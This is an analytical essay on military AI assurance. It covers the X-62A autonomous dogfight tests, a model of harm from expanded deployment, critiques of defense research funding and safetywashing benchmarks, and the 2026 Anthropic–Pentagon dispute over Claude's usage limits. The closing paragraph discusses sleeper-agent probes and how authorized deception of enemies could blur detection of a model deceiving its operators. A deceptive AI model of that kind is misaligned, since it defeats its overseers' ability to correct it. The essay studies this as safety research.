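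The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In October 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### AI pilots in the X-62A

Testing can make the military willing to use a technology it had avoided. One example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program used to increase trust in autonomous aircraft that the armed services hope to use in combat. In September 2023, an AI system flew the jet in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

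The team increased the danger in stages, from defensive maneuvers to attacks in which the jets flew nose to nose. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. According to the laboratory, machine learning had previously been off limits for flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots provided that control, much as a runtime monitor would.

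The program's 21 test flights are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 21 had been identical trials and none had needed a takeover, the true rate of needed takeovers could still have been as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The trials were not identical, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program, sometimes within a day. Officials also kept the AI's win-loss record secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well it fought.

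The program still changed what the Air Force was willing to try. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, planned to fly in the jet to watch the AI in simulated combat. The service was adapting more F-16s for similar tests, and officials hoped to apply the lessons to drones that would fly and fight alongside crewed jets. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test school, thought the lessons applied to any task given to an autonomous system. But in April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told reporters that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no path to flight certification. A lack of assurance therefore still limited deployment in aviation, and a method that convinced the certifiers could have a large effect.

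### Expected harm from more deployments

A simple model shows how safer systems can cause more harm. Let N be the number of deployments, p the probability that a deployment ends in failure, and S the average severity of a failure:

$$\text{Expected harm} = N \times p \times S$$

Suppose the military deploys a system 100 times and it fails in 1% of deployments, for an expected total of one failure. Assurance research then cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, and because officials now trust the system, they deploy it 1,000 times. The expected number of failures rises to two, so expected harm doubles even though each deployment is five times safer.

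If severity stays the same, harm breaks even when deployments grow by the same factor as the failure rate falls:

$$\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{1\%}{0.2\%} = 5$$

Assurance would reduce expected harm with fewer than 500 deployments and increase it with more than 500. This threshold is invented, and there seem to be no public figures on how many extra deployments a given improvement in assurance causes.

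Severity may not stay the same. CNAS points out that organizations usually limit what an AI system can access and do, and that pressure to relax those limits grows as the system becomes more capable. A planning system, for instance, is more useful when it connects to command systems, but its mistakes then have larger consequences. If severity doubled, the break-even point would fall from a fivefold to a 2.5-fold rise in deployments.

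The calculation looks worse for goal-level failures. If 0.8 percentage points of the original 1% failure rate came from ordinary faults and 0.2 from wrong goals, research that removed every ordinary fault and no wrong goals would produce exactly the improvement in the example. Expected goal-level failures would then rise tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, even though the system's overall failure rate had fallen. In this way, reliability research could increase misalignment risk without affecting any system's goals.

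### Harms and benefits missing from the model

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen separately or together. If two failures are expected in 1,000 drone deployments, each drone might have an independent 0.2% chance of failing, or all 1,000 might share a flaw with a 0.2% chance of being triggered in every drone at once. A commander could probably replace two lost drones but might lose a battle if 1,000 failed together. Copies of one trained model share whatever goal it has learned, so wrong goals are more likely than worn parts to cause many failures at the same time.

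The model also counts only failures. A missile that hits the target its operator chose has worked as intended, and it has still killed people. A surveillance system with no errors may do more damage to civil liberties than an inaccurate one. On the other hand, an accurate weapon may spare civilians whom a cruder weapon would have killed, and a reliable evacuation drone may save soldiers. Let W be the average net harm from a deployment that works as intended, with a negative value if it prevents more harm than it causes:

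$$\text{Total harm} = N\,[\,pS + (1-p)W\,]$$

With S equal to 1 and W equal to 0.01, the same change in deployments and failure rate raises total harm from about 2 to about 12. With W equal to −0.01, total harm falls from about zero to about −8, a net benefit. Because nearly all deployments succeed, W can determine whether total harm rises or falls even when it is only one hundredth the size of S. Assurance research can estimate p, but W depends on who uses the system, against whom and why. People will also disagree about how to count an enemy soldier's death.

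N also depends on other countries' decisions. If a rival sees U.S. drones multiply and rushes to field its own with less testing, some of the resulting failures belong in the total. If the drones deter a war, they may prevent far more harm than any failure would cause.

### Basic research with military aims

Some critics object to the purpose of defense research, whatever its effect on failure rates. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They used search software and statistical sorting to find relevant passages, then interpreted those passages themselves.

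Researchers who are uneasy about military money often distinguish basic research (budget code 6.1) from applied research. Widder and colleagues argue that this distinction matters much less morally than researchers think. For example, a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship sought "blue sky" research with no specific application, but it required a connection to long-term national security needs and aimed to train students for the defense workforce. Another basic research call, addressed to historically Black colleges and universities, suggested using laser sensing for artillery targeting. A Navy call on AI solicited basic and applied research together.

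Critics argue that the label gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected to war while stressing its military value in proposals to improve their chances of winning funding. Universities can also classify research in ways that suit them. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted weapons on it.

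Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring "one small problem" argument, in which funders praise the progress of a military technology in a funding call, mention a remaining difficulty, and use it to justify more research. Assurance fits this pattern well. When DARPA describes limited trust in machine learning as an obstacle to using it in defense, it treats the lack of trust as a problem for research to solve rather than a reason to use less machine learning.

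The study examined calls instead of contracts, so it shows what agencies hoped to get, which is not always what they got. Its examples are illustrations, and it does not estimate how common they are. A call's military purpose also doesn't restrict who uses the resulting research. Alignment researchers, for example, now use methods descended from network dissection, which XAI supported. Weapons developers can likewise use open research that a charity funded, so refusing defense money does not prevent the military from using a method.

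### Who decides what is safe enough

Whether a failure rate of 0.2% is acceptable depends on the limit set for it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the people promoting military AI are weakening such limits. It defines a risk threshold as the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it.

Their model is the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found risk analysis. Starr recommended that nuclear power plants impose no more risk than ordinary life does, which he put at about 100 deaths per million people per year. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. The United States set nuclear safety limits through elected representatives, regulators and expert bodies, despite an arms race with the Soviet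 Union.

Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have set their own, citing competition with China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid military adoption. They also argue that these groups use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", with weaker meanings. A system can then appear to meet a demanding standard that does not exist.

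Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish between increasing deployment by improving systems and increasing it by loosening standards. Suppose the military will not field a system that fails more than 0.5% of the time. Research that cuts a system's failure rate from 1% to 0.2% gets it approved, and 1,000 deployments produce two expected failures. If officials instead raise the limit to 1%, they can field the original system without any research, and 1,000 deployments produce ten expected failures. Khlaaf and Myers West want defense systems to meet established assurance standards, so their criticism supports rigorous assurance research but counts against treating a favorable test result as assurance when no one has set a threshold for it.

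Events have partly confirmed their warning about arms-race reasoning. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as CNAS quotes it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But that statement came from the government, and at least one AI company was asking for stricter limits than the government wanted, which doesn't fit their account of technologists pushing weak standards on the public.

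### Safety scores that follow capability

Scores on some safety benchmarks may improve without any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each language model's results on standard ability tests into one general capability score. They then measured how closely each of many safety benchmarks correlated with that score across dozens of models.

"Safetywashing" reports that scores on many safety benchmarks, including common tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely followed models' general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a more capable model, which is what the title means. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability in the same way. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

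The models are now old, and a measure that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, since a more truthful model may be safer. But a funder should ask whether the improvement would have happened anyway. By this standard, work on resisting adaptive attackers is a better use of assurance money than work on ordinary accuracy. However, some measures that are independent of capability, such as the robustness of a camera that reads signs, are also unrelated to a system's goals.

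### Whether the military would build it anyway

The ethical dispute turned to a specific project when AE Studio invited alignment researchers to join AICRAFT, a small DARPA project to test their ideas. An opponent of military work objected that armed forces want AI that is dangerous by design, so aligning AI with their wishes would only help them build more dangerous systems. Defenders replied that the project was basic research and that militaries will build AI whether or not alignment researchers take part. They argued that a boycott would leave the same systems in service with worse alignment.

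The deployment model can test this reply. With assurance, the example had 1,000 deployments and two expected failures. Without it, the failure rate would stay at 1%, so the outcome depends on how many deployments would happen anyway:

| Deployments without assurance | Expected failures without assurance | Expected failures with assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

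Assurance reduces harm if the military would have made more than 200 of the 1,000 deployments without it. The defenders' argument therefore holds even if the research increases deployment, as long as the increase is moderate.

Their assumption is more plausible for language models than for fighter jets. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, although nobody can prove that such a model has the right goals, and the 2026 strategy openly accepts imperfect alignment. The X-62A's AI had no route to certification, so better evidence could lead to deployments that would not otherwise happen.

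The defenders also assume that the research reduces goal-level failures, which are the ones that matter here. If it removes only ordinary faults, each extra deployment it leads to adds goal-level failures, and deployments that would have happened anyway have as many as before. An AICRAFT project on hidden objectives could reduce goal-level failures, but a project that made a drone's vision more accurate could not, even if it were in the same budget category.

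A further assumption is that refusing the funding has no influence. One researcher's refusal probably changes little, because someone else will take the grant, which also limits how much the grant adds to the research that would have happened anyway. A single company that refuses can be replaced too, as Anthropic discovered. A refusal by most of the field would have more effect, since the Pentagon could not easily replace everyone who understands a problem.

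### Whose intentions count

An AI system's developers and operators may want different things from it. A surveillance system aligned with its operator would watch whomever the operator chose. If the developer had trained it to refuse, the operator might call it misaligned and the developer might call it aligned. Testing the system cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the system should do.

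The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told the company to remove its restrictions and make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

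Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Better assurance could remove that objection. The company objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would strengthen this objection, because it would be better at surveillance. Successful assurance research could therefore end a developer's resistance to one military use without ending its resistance to another.

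On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

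Anthropic challenged two related designations in different courts and got opposite results. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude after delivery, but backed away from that claim. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued only that it could not trust the company.

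On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had examined one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign of malice or negligence. It also found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon.

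The appeals court held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request still seemed to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

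Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using language models. In September, the department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month. This supports the view that militaries will adopt language models without a reluctant developer, at least when its competitors are willing. It doesn't show that they would do so as quickly if every leading developer set the same limits.

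Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about thresholds suggests that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should have had the final say. Anthropic set its limits privately, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause leaves every choice within the law to the executive branch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

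According to Constantin, a presidential memo from June 2026 bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws a tool during an operation. But retraining a model to correct a wrong goal is also a modification, so a developer that discovered one might have to wait for permission to fix it. Such delays can be deadly, as at Dhahran, where 28 people died the day before a correction arrived.

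Military users may also want models to behave in ways that make misalignment harder to detect. CNAS observes that companies usually train models to be honest and harmless, while national security work can require secrecy, deception of an enemy and the use of force. A military model would have to deceive some people when authorized, but never its own operators. Anthropic's probes detected sleeper agents from a general signal of planned misbehavior. In a model that deceives enemies on orders, a probe for deception might respond to both authorized deception and deception of operators, so investigators would need a way to identify the intended target.
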